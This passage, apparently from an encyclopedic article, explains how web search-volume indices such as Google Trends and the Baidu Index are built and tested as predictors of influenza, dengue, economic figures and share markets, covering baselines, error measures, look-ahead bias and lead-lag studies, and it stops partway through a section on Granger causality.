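# Web search volumes as predictors of epidemics, prices and financial activity

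## Search-volume indices and how forecasts are tested

Some search engines publish indices showing how interest in a term rises and falls over time. Since the 2000s, researchers have used these search-volume indices to estimate how much influenza is circulating before health agencies release their counts, and to forecast economic figures, share trading, commodity prices and cryptocurrencies. Many of these quantities can be partly predicted from their own past values, since this week's flu level resembles last week's and unemployment rates seldom jump. Researchers therefore need to test whether search data improve a forecast that already uses those past values, not just whether searches and flu cases rise together. The result depends a good deal on how the index is made and how the researcher sets up the comparison.

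### Where the data come from

Most studies use Google Trends, a free website that Google launched on 11 May 2006 with data going back to 2004. A user picks a term, a place and a period and receives a graph, which can be downloaded as a file. The term can be a literal search phrase or a "topic", a group of related searches that Google assembles across spellings and languages. Topics help with ambiguous words such as *apple*, but Google does not publish which searches they include, as Moon and Barlev (2026) point out in their tutorial *Google-Search Data for Psychological Scientists*. Google returns daily values for periods of up to 270 days, weekly values for up to five years, and monthly values for longer periods.

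In China the usual source is the Baidu Index, which has records of searches on the Baidu search engine from June 2006. *Influenza surveillance with Baidu index and attention-based long short-term memory model* describes a keyword's index as a weighted sum of search frequencies, with separate series for desktop computers, mobile devices and both together. Baidu offers the index only for preset keywords, according to *Cross-Country Comparison of Public Awareness, Rumors, and Behavioral Responses*, a study of COVID-19 searches. Because the index measures the number of searches rather than a share of all searches, it also rises when more people use Baidu.

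Getting Google Trends data in bulk has always been difficult. For years researchers relied on unofficial software packages, chiefly pytrends for Python and gtrendsR for R. Google supports neither, and the maintainers of pytrends archived it in April 2025. On 24 July 2025 Google (2025) announced an official Google Trends API as an early test version ("alpha"). It supplies daily, weekly, monthly or yearly values for a rolling window of 1,800 days, about five years, ending two days before the request. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Begin Approving The First Google Trends API Applications* quoted Google's plan to admit a very small first group of testers from mid-September 2025. A year later, *Explaining Google Trends* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the API was still an alpha open only by application, with no price or general release date. Google also has an older interface for health research,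 Google Extended Trends for Health, whose users must apply and may not share the data.

The new API fixes one of the website's worst defects, described below, but its five-year window is short for forecasting. It covers about five flu seasons, or 60 monthly unemployment figures, and researchers must split these data between fitting a model and testing it.

### How Google builds the index

Google starts from a sample of its searches because the full log would take too long to process. It drops repeated searches by the same person within a short time, queries with apostrophes and other special characters, and searches that its own AI products generate. It also adds a little random noise to protect privacy. The noise shows most on terms that few people look up, according to Google's *FAQ about Google Trends data*. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) report in *Restoring the Forecasting Power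 of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* that Google stores results for 24 hours and then draws a new sample, so the same request can return somewhat different histories on Monday and Tuesday.

Google next divides the number of searches for the term by the number of all searches in the same place and period to get the term's share. Suppose people make 1,000 searches for *fever* out of 10 million in one week, and 1,200 out of 15 million in a later week. Although the count rises, the share falls from 100 to 80 per million, so the index falls too. A falling line in Google Trends therefore means that a term's share of searches is shrinking, even though the number of searches for it may be growing.

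Google then scales the shares so that the highest one in the requested period becomes 100:

index in week t = 100 × (share in week t) ÷ (highest share in the period)

and rounds the result to a whole number. Two special values appear at the bottom of the scale. A share too small to round up to 1 appears as "<1". A zero means something else: the term had too few searches to pass a privacy threshold that Google does not disclose. Moon and Barlev accordingly treat zeros as missing data. A forecaster who feeds them into a regression as true zeros is telling the model that interest vanished in weeks when it may only have dipped.

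To illustrate the scaling, suppose a term has shares of 50, 80 and 200 per million in three successive weeks. A researcher who downloads the index after the third week sees 25, 40 and 100. In the fourth week the share jumps to 400, and the researcher downloads the whole period again.

| Week | Share per million | Index, downloaded after week 3 | Index, downloaded after week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 13 |
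| 2 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 400 | not yet available | 100 |

Later data have changed every past value, although the past searches are the same. Rounding has also lost some precision. The share in week 2 was 1.6 times that in week 1, but in the second download the ratio is 20 to 13, or about 1.54. A sharper spike can hide the differences completely. If one day had 1,000 times the interest of all the others, every other day would show as "<1".

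Google also scales terms requested together to the highest point among them, so a popular term can reduce a rare term's values to a few low integers.

Suppose a model fitted on the first download adds 0.02 percentage points of flu activity for each point of the index. Week 3 then contributes 2 percentage points with the first download but only 1 with the second. The forecaster must therefore refit the model at every download or put the series back on a common scale. Values from Google's API don't have this problem because they keep the same scale from one request to the next, although they are still not counts of searches.

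Researchers who need a long daily series have to build it from pieces. They download overlapping windows and multiply one window by the factor that makes it match the other on the shared days. *Regularity in Cryptocurrency Market Cycles* (2026) uses 90-day windows that overlap by 30 days, from January 2015 to August 2026. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) uses overlaps of 45 days and obtains 1,919 daily values for each term. Errors in the scaling factors multiply along the chain, so a noisy overlap in 2016 shifts every later window. As a last step, both papers rescale the whole joined series so that its peak is 100, which causes problems in forecasting.

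### Nowcasts, forecasts and the baseline

Official figures arrive late. US hospitals' influenza admissions, for instance, come out weekly with a one-week delay, while Google Trends offers partial figures for the current week. A nowcast estimates the current value before the official figure appears, and a forecast estimates a future value. A nowcast can use searches from the week it estimates, whereas a forecast of next week can use only searches already made. Searches are most likely to help in a nowcast, because they cover a period that has no official figure yet.

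Either kind of estimate needs a baseline, the simple method that a search-based model must beat before anyone can say that searches add something. The simplest baseline is the naive forecast, which repeats the latest published value. Writing yₜ for the quantity in week t and ŷₜ for the estimate of it:

ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁

An autoregressive (AR) model asks more of the past. It is a regression that predicts a series from several of its own earlier values:

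yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + b₂yₜ₋₂ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

Here a and the b's are coefficients estimated from past data, p is the number of earlier weeks in the model, and eₜ is the model's error. Unlike the naive forecast, a model with two past weeks can account for momentum, meaning that if flu rose last week, it will probably rise again.

To test searches, the researcher adds one term, the search index sₜ with its own coefficient c:

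yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + b₂yₜ₋₂ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ + c·sₜ + eₜ

For a forecast one week ahead, sₜ₋₁ takes the place of sₜ. If c is zero, the two models are the same, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the searches. Djorno and colleagues make this comparison for US influenza admissions, running a more complex relative of the AR model with and without search data. Many studies compare a search model with a weaker benchmark, such as the naive forecast, or with none, and their results can look impressive without showing whether search data improve the forecast.

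Share prices have so little momentum that the naive forecast, which repeats the last price, is hard to improve on. For flu, an autoregressive (AR) model is usually harder to beat than the naive forecast. If a series has a strong yearly pattern, a fair baseline should also account for the season.

### Measuring the gain

Adding a search term to an ordinary regression can never worsen the fit on the data used to estimate the model, even when the term is pure noise, because the regression can set the term's coefficient, c, to zero. A better in-sample fit is therefore weak evidence that the term is useful. Out-of-sample tests evaluate the model on data not used to fit it.

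The usual version is the rolling test. A researcher might fit the model on weeks 1 to 104, forecast week 105, and record the error, then fit on weeks 2 to 105, forecast week 106, and so on to the end of the series. Some researchers keep every old week, so the window grows. A shorter window adapts faster when people change how they search but gives less steady coefficients. The COVID-19 study above used windows of 400 days.

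Two summaries of the errors are common. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so one large error raises it more than several small ones with the same total. The relative error is the model's MAE or RMSE divided by the baseline's, and it is below 1 when the model is more accurate.

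The following invented figures show how much the choice of baseline can matter. The target is the percentage of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning fever with cough or sore throat. It was 2.0% in the week before the test.

| Week | Actual | Naive | AR | AR with searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
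| 4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| **RMSE** | | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| **MAE** | | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The search model has a relative RMSE of 0.56 against the naive forecast, which a paper could report as a 44% cut in error. Its relative RMSE against the AR model is 0.90. Most of the improvement over the naive forecast came from using more past flu data, and the searches cut the remaining error by a tenth. In week 4, when the epidemic turned, the naive forecast was the closest of the three.

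Studies of share returns (the percentage change in price) often report the out-of-sample R-squared instead:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of the baseline's squared errors)

The out-of-sample R-squared equals 1 minus the square of the relative RMSE, so the two give the same information. In the example it is 0.69 against the naive forecast and 0.19 against the AR model. Zero means no gain over the baseline, and unlike the ordinary R-squared, it is negative when the model does worse. For returns, the baseline is usually the average return up to the date of the forecast.

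Four weeks are too few to show that the search model is better, and even over several years a small gain may be luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. It subtracts the search model's squared error from the baseline's for each week, then assesses whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. In the example the differences are 0.03, −0.03, 0 and 0.11. Their average, 0.0275, is only about one standard error from zero, and nearly all of it comes from week 4. In practice the test must also allow for errors that are correlated from week to week, as they generally are in forecasts several weeks ahead.

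The Diebold-Mariano test is not well suited to cases where one model contains the other, as the AR model with searches contains the plain AR model. Even if searches are useless, the larger model's estimate of c will be slightly off zero, which adds noise to its forecasts, so it should do a little worse than the baseline. Todd Clark and Kenneth West published a correction in 2007. For each week, it adds back the squared gap between the two forecasts, a measure of that noise, before averaging. In the example, the correction raises the average from 0.0275 to 0.035.

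The Diebold-Mariano test therefore assesses the accuracy of the forecasts as the researcher made them, while the Clark-West test assesses whether the search term has any predictive content after adjusting for the error added by estimating its coefficient. A study can report a significant Clark-West result and a relative error of 1.01, which means that searches carry some information but a forecaster would still have done better without them. The relative error matters more to someone who has to issue a forecast.

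### Data vintage and look-ahead bias

A historical test of a forecasting method should use the data that was available at the time. The version of a series available on a given date, before later revisions, is called a data vintage. An agency might report influenza-like illness (ILI) at 3.0% for a week and raise it to 3.4% a month later, after slower clinics send in their figures. A forecaster working that week would have had the 3.0% figure, but a researcher who downloads the series years later gets 3.4% unless someone saved the earlier version. Search indices also have vintages, because each download is scaled to its own peak and based on its own sample, and because Google has sometimes changed how it collects the data.

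Testing a forecast with information that nobody had at the time inflates the result. This error is called look-ahead bias, and it has four main sources in this field.

The choice of search terms can leak information from the test period into a forecast. If a researcher screens 1,000 unrelated terms against the flu record at the 5% significance level, about 50 will pass by chance. If the researcher selects terms using the whole period and then "forecasts" part of it, the selection already reflects the outcomes being forecast. Subtler versions of this error are common. Nobody in 2018 would have put *coronavirus* in a model of respiratory illness, and a list of flu terms that Google ranks as popular over the whole period since 2004 may include some that became popular only after the weeks under test. Researchers can avoid the error by choosing terms from the training data alone and choosing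 again each time the training window moves.

Scaling over the whole period is another source, though how much harm it does depends on the model. Multiplying an entire search series by a constant does not change the forecasts of an ordinary linear regression, because the coefficient c adjusts in proportion. Only the rounding still matters, and it tends to hurt the search model more than help it. A trading rule that sells whenever the index passes 60, however, does depend on the scale. In the worked example, it would have sold in week 3 on the first download, when the index stood at 100, but not on the second, which shows 50. The 50 contains information about the future, since it can only occur if another week in the period has twice the interest. Models that penalise large coefficients can also change their forecasts with the scale. *Regularity in Cryptocurrency Market Cycles* expresses each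 market variable as a multiple of its value on the day the cycle opened, which any observer knew from then on, but it scales its search index to the highest value in the full record. That index is fine for describing past cycles, but it could not have existed in that form in 2016.

Smoothing can similarly give a forecast information from the future. Djorno and colleagues criticise several earlier studies for removing noise from the search series with methods that use the whole record, including weeks after the forecast date. The smoothed value for the week before an epidemic peak then already reflects the coming rise. Djorno and colleagues instead redo the smoothing at each step, using only the data up to that point.

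The remaining source of bias is revised target data. If the AR model receives last month's final figure when a forecaster would have had only a first estimate, the baseline uses information that was not yet available. This can make search data look less useful than it is, because part of its value in a nowcast is that it arrives when the official number is late or provisional. Forecasts can still be scored against the final figure, which is the best available measure of what happened, but models should not receive that figure as an input before its release date.

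The sound procedure is to save every official release and every download of the index on the day. Few researchers did this from the start, and the website provides only the current version of past data. A partial substitute is to request a period that ends on the forecast date, so that later peaks don't affect the scaling. This restores the scale the forecaster would have seen, but the index is still calculated from today's sample.

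## Why searches might carry advance information

A search index can improve on a baseline forecast only if it contains information about the target that the target's past published figures do not. For flu cases and unemployment, that would mostly be recent changes that official figures do not yet show. For purchases, it may be people's plans to buy, and for shares, it may be private investors' interest. However, economists have a general reason to doubt that any public signal can forecast share prices for long.

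### Late official figures

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gathers weekly flu reports from doctors, and in 2009 it usually took one to two weeks to process and post them. People who fall ill search much sooner. Goel (2009), in *The Future is Yesterday*, put the gap between actual cases and searches at about a day. On this account, searches follow the illness but precede the CDC's reports.

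Monthly economic figures are also published with a delay. In the blog post *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, Varian and Choi (2009), Google's chief economist and a colleague, give the example of car sales. The official figure for March comes out around the middle of April, but anyone can see in March how often people are searching for cars.

The argument assumes that sick people search more than healthy ones, but for years researchers had little direct evidence of this. Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues (2021), in *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*, provided some by surveying 654 Americans who had agreed to let a market research firm record their browsing. People in households with fever and cough were 57% more likely to make a flu-related search than people in households without, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 134%. The difference was only about five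 flu searches per million searches.

The survey also showed that flu searches are a noisy measure of illness. People who search a lot look up flu even when nobody at home is ill. Mothers made many flu searches whether or not their children were sick, while fathers made over eight times as many when a child was ill as when all were well, though that estimate was very imprecise. A third of respondents had looked up their symptoms online without seeing a health professional, and only 6% had done the reverse. The usual US flu figure counts doctor visits, so searches cover many people missing from the official data. A regression can adjust for this if the ratio of searchers to patients stays steady, but a health scare can change that ratio within days.

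ARGO, a flu model published in 2015, formalizes the reporting-delay argument with a hidden Markov model, in which search volumes depend on an underlying flu level that is not directly observed. Because people don't plan to catch flu, searches by sick people can improve a forecast of next week's flu only by improving the estimate of this week's.

### Plans to buy

People can search for a product before they buy it. In a standard model of consumer behaviour that *Forecasting new product diffusion using both patent citation and web search traffic* applies to search data, a person becomes aware of a need, looks for information, compares the options, decides, and then uses what they bought. Searches happen mainly in the second of these five stages, so they might forecast sales.

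How far ahead searches can forecast should depend on how long people deliberate. *Searching Choices* makes this point and cites a study in which search volume predicted the opening-weekend takings of films, the first-month sales of video games and the chart positions of songs. New releases also have no sales history, so no autoregressive baseline is available. For a product that has sold steadily for years, past sales provide a much stronger baseline.

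Searches for a product do not always lead to a sale, since some people look up cars they will never buy and others search after the purchase, for a manual or a repair shop. Varian and Choi suggested that search data might be most useful at turning points, for instance when searches for estate agents jump in a town where house sales have been flat. An autoregressive model, which forecasts from past sales, will tend to miss the change until sales move.

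### Investor attention

For shares, the argument rests on the searches coming from private investors. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean proposed in 2008 that these investors mostly buy shares that have caught their eye, and *In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2010) sets out the reasoning. Someone who wants to buy a share has thousands to choose from and cannot study them all, so they choose from the few they have noticed. Most private investors sell only shares they already own, so when a company suddenly gets noticed, many people can buy its shares but few can sell them. The buyers' orders push the price up. If the attention came without news about the company's prospects, the price should later fall back. Economists call the temporary rise price pressure.

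Testing the idea requires a measure of investor attention. Earlier studies inferred it from trading volume, extreme price moves or press coverage. But volume changes for many reasons, and investors may not read an article. Da and colleagues argue that people who type a share's ticker symbol into Google are certainly paying attention to it, and that most of them are probably private investors, since professionals have services such as Bloomberg. The theory implies that a jump in searches precedes a short rise in price and then a reversal. Both should be larger for small companies, whose prices move more when orders arrive, and for shares that private investors trade heavily. Da and colleagues found this sequence in US shares from 2004 to 2008.

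Trading data also provide evidence on attention. In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied users of Robinhood, a US trading app popular with inexperienced investors. When the app broke down, trading fell most in the shares getting the most attention, which suggests that attention was driving the purchases. The shares that Robinhood users bought most each day underperformed comparable investments by an average of 4.7% over the next 20 days.

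Because the attention theory predicts a rise in price and then a fall, researchers can interpret either one after a search spike as the effect of attention unless they fix the period in advance. The Robinhood favourites fell within 20 days, while the price rises that Da and colleagues measured lasted about two weeks and took up to a year to reverse. The signal is also likely to be faint, because, as Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013) point out in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, only a small fraction of the people who search for a term go on to trade.

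### The efficient-market objection

Because search data are public, the efficient-market argument implies that any profit in them should attract the trades that remove it. If a jump in searches for a share on Monday reliably came before a 1% rise in its price by Friday, traders who noticed the pattern would buy on Monday. Their buying would raise the price at once, and the search data would no longer forecast the rise. According to *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a survey from Australia's central bank, prices in an efficient market respond only to the part of the news that nobody anticipated, so they move more or less at random around a trend that rewards investors for risk. The survey judged this to be at least approximately true of share prices.

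A predictive pattern may last for a while because traders first have to discover it. Timmermann and Granger (2002) argue in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* that stable patterns "self-destruct" once many investors find them. A search signal that worked from 2004 to 2008 may therefore have stopped working by the time anyone read about it, and a test that pools data from before and after it stopped would mix the two periods. Some patterns can last because exploiting them costs more than it earns. Price pressure in small companies is a plausible example, since their shares are the most expensive to trade.

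The objection has much less force for trading volume and for volatility, the size of an asset's price swings in either direction. A trader who knows that a share will move 5% this week, but not which way, has no reason to buy it rather than sell it. Traders can bet on the size of a move through options, contracts that gain value when volatility rises. Those bets change the price of the options but need not make the share less volatile, so volatility and volume can stay predictable for years. Both also tend to persist from week to week, so their past values are already a good guide to future ones. The objection does not apply to flu or unemployment, because traders acting on a forecast would not change either one.

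### Searches that follow events

Causation can also run the other way. News of an epidemic prompts healthy people to search for the disease, and a sharp price rise prompts people to look up the asset. Search volume then moves with the epidemic or the price but gives a forecaster little new information.

*The digital traces of bubbles* (2014) found that Bitcoin searches rose two to four days after the price did. More searches then led to more talk on Twitter and more new users, both of which raised the price. However, the estimated effect of price on searches (0.386) was larger than the effects of Twitter talk (0.1) and new users (0.137) on price, and the direct effect of searches on price was negative. *The link between Bitcoin and Google Trends attention* (Aslanidis, Bariviera and López, 2021) likewise found that Bitcoin returns and searches influence each other over periods of up to six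 days. For volatility, more information flowed from Bitcoin to searches than in the other direction.

During a health scare, an early peak in public attention can be misleading. *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* compared weekly cases in four countries with Reddit comments and views of Wikipedia pages. Attention peaked before cases did, then dropped sharply while both cases and news coverage stayed high, so the early peak probably reflects people losing interest. If searches behave the same way, a model fitted to the start of an epidemic will underestimate the rest of it. Single news stories cause smaller errors of the same kind. Wojcik and colleagues used trained readers to sort searches by hand, partly to remove queries such as "Obama sore throat", which reflect the news and not the searcher's health.

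### How much a baseline leaves to explain

All these arguments concern whether searches and the target are related. How much they improve a forecast depends on what is left after the baseline has done its work, and the partial correlation measures this. To find it, a researcher predicts the target from its past values and keeps the errors, then predicts the search index from the same past values and keeps those errors too. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of errors. With a single past value in the baseline, it follows from three ordinary correlations:

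partial correlation = (q − h·m) ÷ √((1 − h²)(1 − m²))

Here h is the correlation between the last published figure and the target, q is the correlation between the search index and the target, and m is the correlation between the two predictors. If the index were related to the target only through the last published figure, its correlation with the target would be h·m. Adding the index to a linear regression on the last published figure reduces the squared error by a fraction equal to the squared partial correlation.

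Suppose that last week's flu figure has a correlation of 0.96 with this week's, that the search index has one of 0.95, and that the two predictors have one of 0.94 with each other. The index alone leaves 9.8% of the variance unexplained and last week's figure alone leaves 7.8%. Goel found the same order in real data for the south-eastern US, where the two latest flu reports predicted slightly better than searches did. With both predictors, 5.9% remains:

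partial correlation = (0.95 − 0.96 × 0.94) ÷ √(0.0784 × 0.1164) ≈ 0.50

The square of 0.50 is 0.25, so searches remove a quarter of the squared error, which lowers the RMSE by about 13%. Even an index with a correlation of 0.95 makes a useful forecast only moderately better. The table shows how the gain changes with the correlations.

| Case | h | q | m | Unexplained by last figure | Unexplained by both | Cut in squared error |
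|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure one week old | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 7.8% | 5.9% | 25% |
| Official figure two weeks old | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 22.6% | 8.9% | 61% |
| More persistent target | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 16% |
| Searches that echo the last figure | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0% |

The index has the same correlation with the target in every row, but the gain ranges from zero to 61%. In the last row, people search mainly in response to last week's published figure, as they might when a flu report makes the news, so the baseline already contains all the useful information in the index.

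Reporting delay has the largest effect. When official data are two weeks old, the baseline becomes much worse while the index stays current, so gains should grow with delay. In an early check, Wojcik and colleagues added a search signal to a seasonal model of past US flu figures, using searches from the same week as the target. The signal cut the RMSE from 0.261 to 0.234, or 10%, when official data were one week old, and from 0.456 to 0.386, or 15%, when they were two weeks old. The gain also grew with delay in Delaware, New Mexico, New York and Washington, DC. These increases are much smaller than in the example, where the cut in RMSE goes from 13% to 37%.

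Search data should improve forecasts less when the target is more persistent. Last month's unemployment rate, for instance, already explains most of this month's. Yet Varian and Choi (2009), in *Predicting Initial Claims for Unemployment Benefits*, reported that searches cut the mean absolute error of one-week-ahead forecasts of new US benefit claims by 15.74%, compared with a model of past claims. The third row of the table implies a cut in RMSE of about 8%. The post appeared in July 2009, soon after claims had peaked in the recession. Past values are least reliable as predictors near a turning point, which may account for part of the gain.

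For share returns, the baseline leaves nearly all the variance unexplained, but the efficient-market argument implies that searches will explain hardly any of it, so gains should be smaller here than anywhere else. If the search index had a correlation of 0.05 with next week's return, it would cut the squared error by 0.25% and the RMSE by about 0.13%. However, estimating the index's coefficient from n observations raises the expected squared error by a fraction of roughly 1/n, which is about 1% with two years of weekly data, or four times the gain. The search model would need some 400 weeks of data, nearly eight years, for the gain to offset this estimation error, and the relationship would have to stay the same throughout.

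## Correlation and lead-lag studies

The earliest studies fitted one equation to the whole record and measured how closely searches moved with the target. In a lead-lag study, the researcher also shifts the search series by one week, two weeks and so on, recalculates the fit each time, and takes the best-fitting shift as the lead. A lead of two weeks means searches in week 1 match the target in week 3 better than in any other week. Most of these studies leave out the target's own past values, and nearly all judge the fit on the same data that produced it. They can show that searches and the target are related, but not how much searches would improve on a baseline forecast.

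### Flu

When researchers first tried to track flu through searches, Google did not share its search data with outsiders. Eysenbach (2009), in *Infodemiology and Infoveillance*, describes how he got around this in Canada during the 2004–05 flu season. He bought a Google advertisement that appeared when Canadians searched for "flu" or "flu symptoms". It asked whether they had the flu and linked to a website for patients. Google reported to him, as it does to any advertiser, how often the advertisement appeared and how many people clicked on it. The number of clicks correlated at about 0.9 with flu cases in the following week, and searches ran about a week ahead of visits to the doctors who report flu to the authorities. The advertisement cost about 366 Canadian dollars for the season.

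Clicks may be a cleaner signal than searches. In MIT Technology Review's *sick searchers help track flu*, Eysenbach argued that counting clicks excludes many people who have only heard about flu in the news. But the study covered a single season with one main rise and fall, so any series that rose and fell at about the same time would have correlated well with flu. An earlier attempt to detect the 2003 SARS outbreak from search behaviour failed because the method was not sensitive enough.

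Polgreen, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Using Internet Searches for Influenza Surveillance*, had a longer record, from March 2004 to May 2008, because two of them worked for Yahoo. They counted US searches containing "flu" or "influenza" as a share of all Yahoo searches, excluding those that mentioned bird flu, pandemics or vaccination. They fitted separate equations for the percentage of laboratory cultures positive for influenza and the number of deaths from pneumonia and influenza. Each equation contained a constant, a time trend and searches from an earlier week. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) at six of the eleven lags they tried.

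| Searches made | R² for positive cultures | R² for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same week | 0.467 | 0.208 |
| 1 week earlier | 0.472 | 0.279 |
| 2 weeks earlier | 0.457 | 0.342 |
| 3 weeks earlier | 0.436 | 0.388 |
| 5 weeks earlier | 0.389 | 0.423 |
| 10 weeks earlier | 0.231 | 0.277 |

Polgreen and colleagues concluded that searches predicted cultures one to three weeks ahead and deaths up to five weeks ahead. The evidence for a lead over cultures is thin because the best lag beats no lag by only 0.005. The five-week lead over deaths is much clearer, but flu deaths usually peak a few weeks after infections, so cultures should give early warning of deaths too. The equation for deaths includes neither cultures nor past deaths, so the study cannot show whether searches would have given health officials any information that they lacked from the laboratories.

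The fit also varied by region. The equation using searches from two weeks earlier explained 57% of the variance in cultures in the East South Central states and 17% in the Mid-Atlantic states. Polgreen and colleagues suggest that events in one region may prompt searches in another. They also caution that four years of data limit the conclusions. Successive weeks in a flu season are so alike that 200 weeks provide far fewer than 200 independent observations, which makes the p-values below 0.001 weaker evidence than they appear.

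Seasonality alone can produce a lead. Suppose that flu follows a smooth yearly wave, and that searches for some winter product follow the same wave but peak five weeks earlier. The correlation between the two is cos(2π × 5 ÷ 52), or about 0.82. Shifting the searches five weeks later raises the correlation to 1, so they seem to predict flu perfectly more than a month ahead, even though they contain no information about flu beyond the time of year.

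Seasonality probably explains some of the longer leads in the literature. The scoping review *Influenza surveillance systems using traditional and alternative sources of data* found ten studies of search queries or page views. Searches on a Swedish medical website peaked one or two weeks before official measures of flu. Searches on Baidu matched China's national case counts best with no shift, and in the city of Tianjin the best match came with no shift or a shift of one week in either direction, depending on the term. In Liaoning province, 17 of the 46 search terms tested correlated strongly with flu cases, some of them most strongly at a lag of one, two or three months. Because people search for flu within about a day of falling ill, a three-month lead is more likely to come from seasonal patterns than from early symptoms.

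The correlation also depends on the search term and the target. *Using Google Trends for Influenza Surveillance in South China* compared searches for several terms with official data from 2008 to 2011. Searches for *fever* had a correlation of 0.73 with influenza-like illness, against 0.51 for *H1N1*. In the official data, influenza-like illness and laboratory-confirmed flu had a correlation of only 0.56. Searches for *fever* therefore tracked visits for flu symptoms better than the laboratory results did, presumably because many illnesses cause fever. This makes them useful for estimating doctor visits, but not for estimating how much influenza is circulating.

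### Dengue

Chan, Sahai and colleagues (2011), in *Using Web Search Query Data to Monitor Dengue Epidemics*, applied the Google Flu Trends method of choosing queries by how well they matched past official figures to dengue, a mosquito-borne disease, in five countries. For each country they ranked Google queries by correlation with official dengue counts and discarded those plainly unrelated to the disease. They then added queries to a model one at a time, starting with the best match, and stopped when another query no longer improved the fit. No country's model used more than ten queries. If a daily value was more than five standard deviations from the mean of the previous four weeks, they replaced it with a continuation of the recent trend, to reduce the effect of bursts of searching caused by news or panic.

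Unlike most correlation studies, this one excluded a full dengue season from the fitting for each country. The table gives the correlations between estimated and official counts.

| Country | Frequency of case data | Whole record | Season kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | Weekly | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Brazil | Monthly | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| India | Monthly | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Indonesia | Monthly | 0.90 | 0.94 |
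| Singapore | Weekly | 0.82 | 0.94 |

These are high correlations, and the separate season makes it unlikely that the queries matched by luck. But a season of monthly data has only 12 values, and dengue returns in yearly waves, so a copy of the previous year's curve might also have scored well. Chan and colleagues did not make that comparison, and their model does not use past cases as an input. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, so a model that doubled every count would score the same. The model overestimated Bolivia's 2007 season and underestimated India's in 2005. India's main outbreak that year was in West Bengal, where people used Google much less than in Delhi or Mumbai.

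Chan and colleagues did not measure a lead, and argue that they did not need one. Search data are available almost immediately, whereas official dengue counts take a few days in Singapore and months or even years in the World Health Organization's international database. This reporting-delay argument implies that searches should add far more in countries where official counts take longer.

Later results vary widely. *Internet-based Surveillance Systems and Infectious Diseases Prediction* (McClymont, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 studies of influenza, dengue and COVID-19 published since 2013. The correlation between dengue and searches was 0.937 for the best term in Indonesia but only 0.405 in Manila. For COVID-19, one study found that searches for *runny nose* peaked 11 days before cases, *cough* nine days before and *anosmia* (loss of smell) three days before. Such leads are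 weak evidence of early warning, because public attention to COVID-19 faded while cases were still rising, which could by itself make searches peak first. The review did not average the results because the studies' methods differed too much.

### Shares

The evidence is most consistent for trading volume, the number of shares that change hands. *Complex Dynamics of Our Economic Life on Different Scales* (Preis, Reith and Stanley, 2010) compared Google searches for the names of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with weekly trading in their shares, and found that the two tended to rise and fall together. Weekly data cannot show whether the searches came just before the trades or just after, and a company's results announcement would cause both searches and trades.

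*Web Search Queries Can Predict Stock Market Volumes* (Bordino, Battiston and colleagues, 2012) compares daily Yahoo searches with trading in the shares of the NASDAQ-100, an index dominated by technology companies, from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Searches and trading were correlated on the same day, and in many cases searches rose a day or more before a peak in trading. However, the data cover only one year, which included no major change in how people traded.

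Prices are a harder target. Da, Engelberg and Gao published the final version of *In Search of Attention* in 2011, with a sample drawn from the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest US companies. Their measure compares searches for a company's ticker symbol with the recent norm:

abnormal searches = log(index this week) − log(median index over the previous eight weeks)

Abnormal search volume is the logarithm of the search index minus the logarithm of the median, so an index of 60 and a median of 40 give log(1.5), or about 0.41. Scaling the whole series up or down leaves this difference unchanged, so later peaks in searches can distort the measure only through rounding. Shares whose abnormal searches rose went on to beat similar shares by more than 0.3 percentage points over the next two weeks, but nearly all of the gain disappeared within a year. The effect was stronger in shares that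 private investors trade heavily, as the attention theory predicts. Newly listed companies with a large rise in searches in the week before listing gained about 6 percentage points more on the first day than the others, but later did worse.

A gain of 0.3 percentage points can be statistically clear when averaged over thousands of shares, but it is minor for any one share, since the share prices of small companies often move by several per cent in a week. Da and colleagues estimated the effect from the full 2004–2008 sample, so nobody could have used their estimate to trade during those years.

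The same three economists then turned from single companies to the mood of the whole market. *The Sum of All FEARS* (2015) combines daily US searches for worrying terms such as *recession*, *bankruptcy* and *unemployment* into an index. Every six months, they chose from 118 terms the 30 most strongly associated with falling share prices up to that point. From 2004 to 2011, a rise of one standard deviation in the index accompanied a fall of about 0.19% in the S&P 500 on the same day, and prices recovered over the next few days. High values also preceded a temporary rise in volatility and a flow of money out of share funds and into bond funds.

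The fall on the same day could have caused the searches, since people worry when markets drop. The recovery comes after the searches, so it is better evidence that they predict returns. But prices sometimes bounce back after a sharp fall anyway, so the test needs to control for recent returns. Da and colleagues did this by including past returns in their equations.

### Granger causality

The usual way to take account of the target's past is a test that Clive Granger proposed in 1969. Searches "Granger-cause" a target if adding past searches improves the fit of an AR model of that target. The researcher fits the model with and without the search terms and compares the two sums of squared errors, S₁ with searches and S₀ without:

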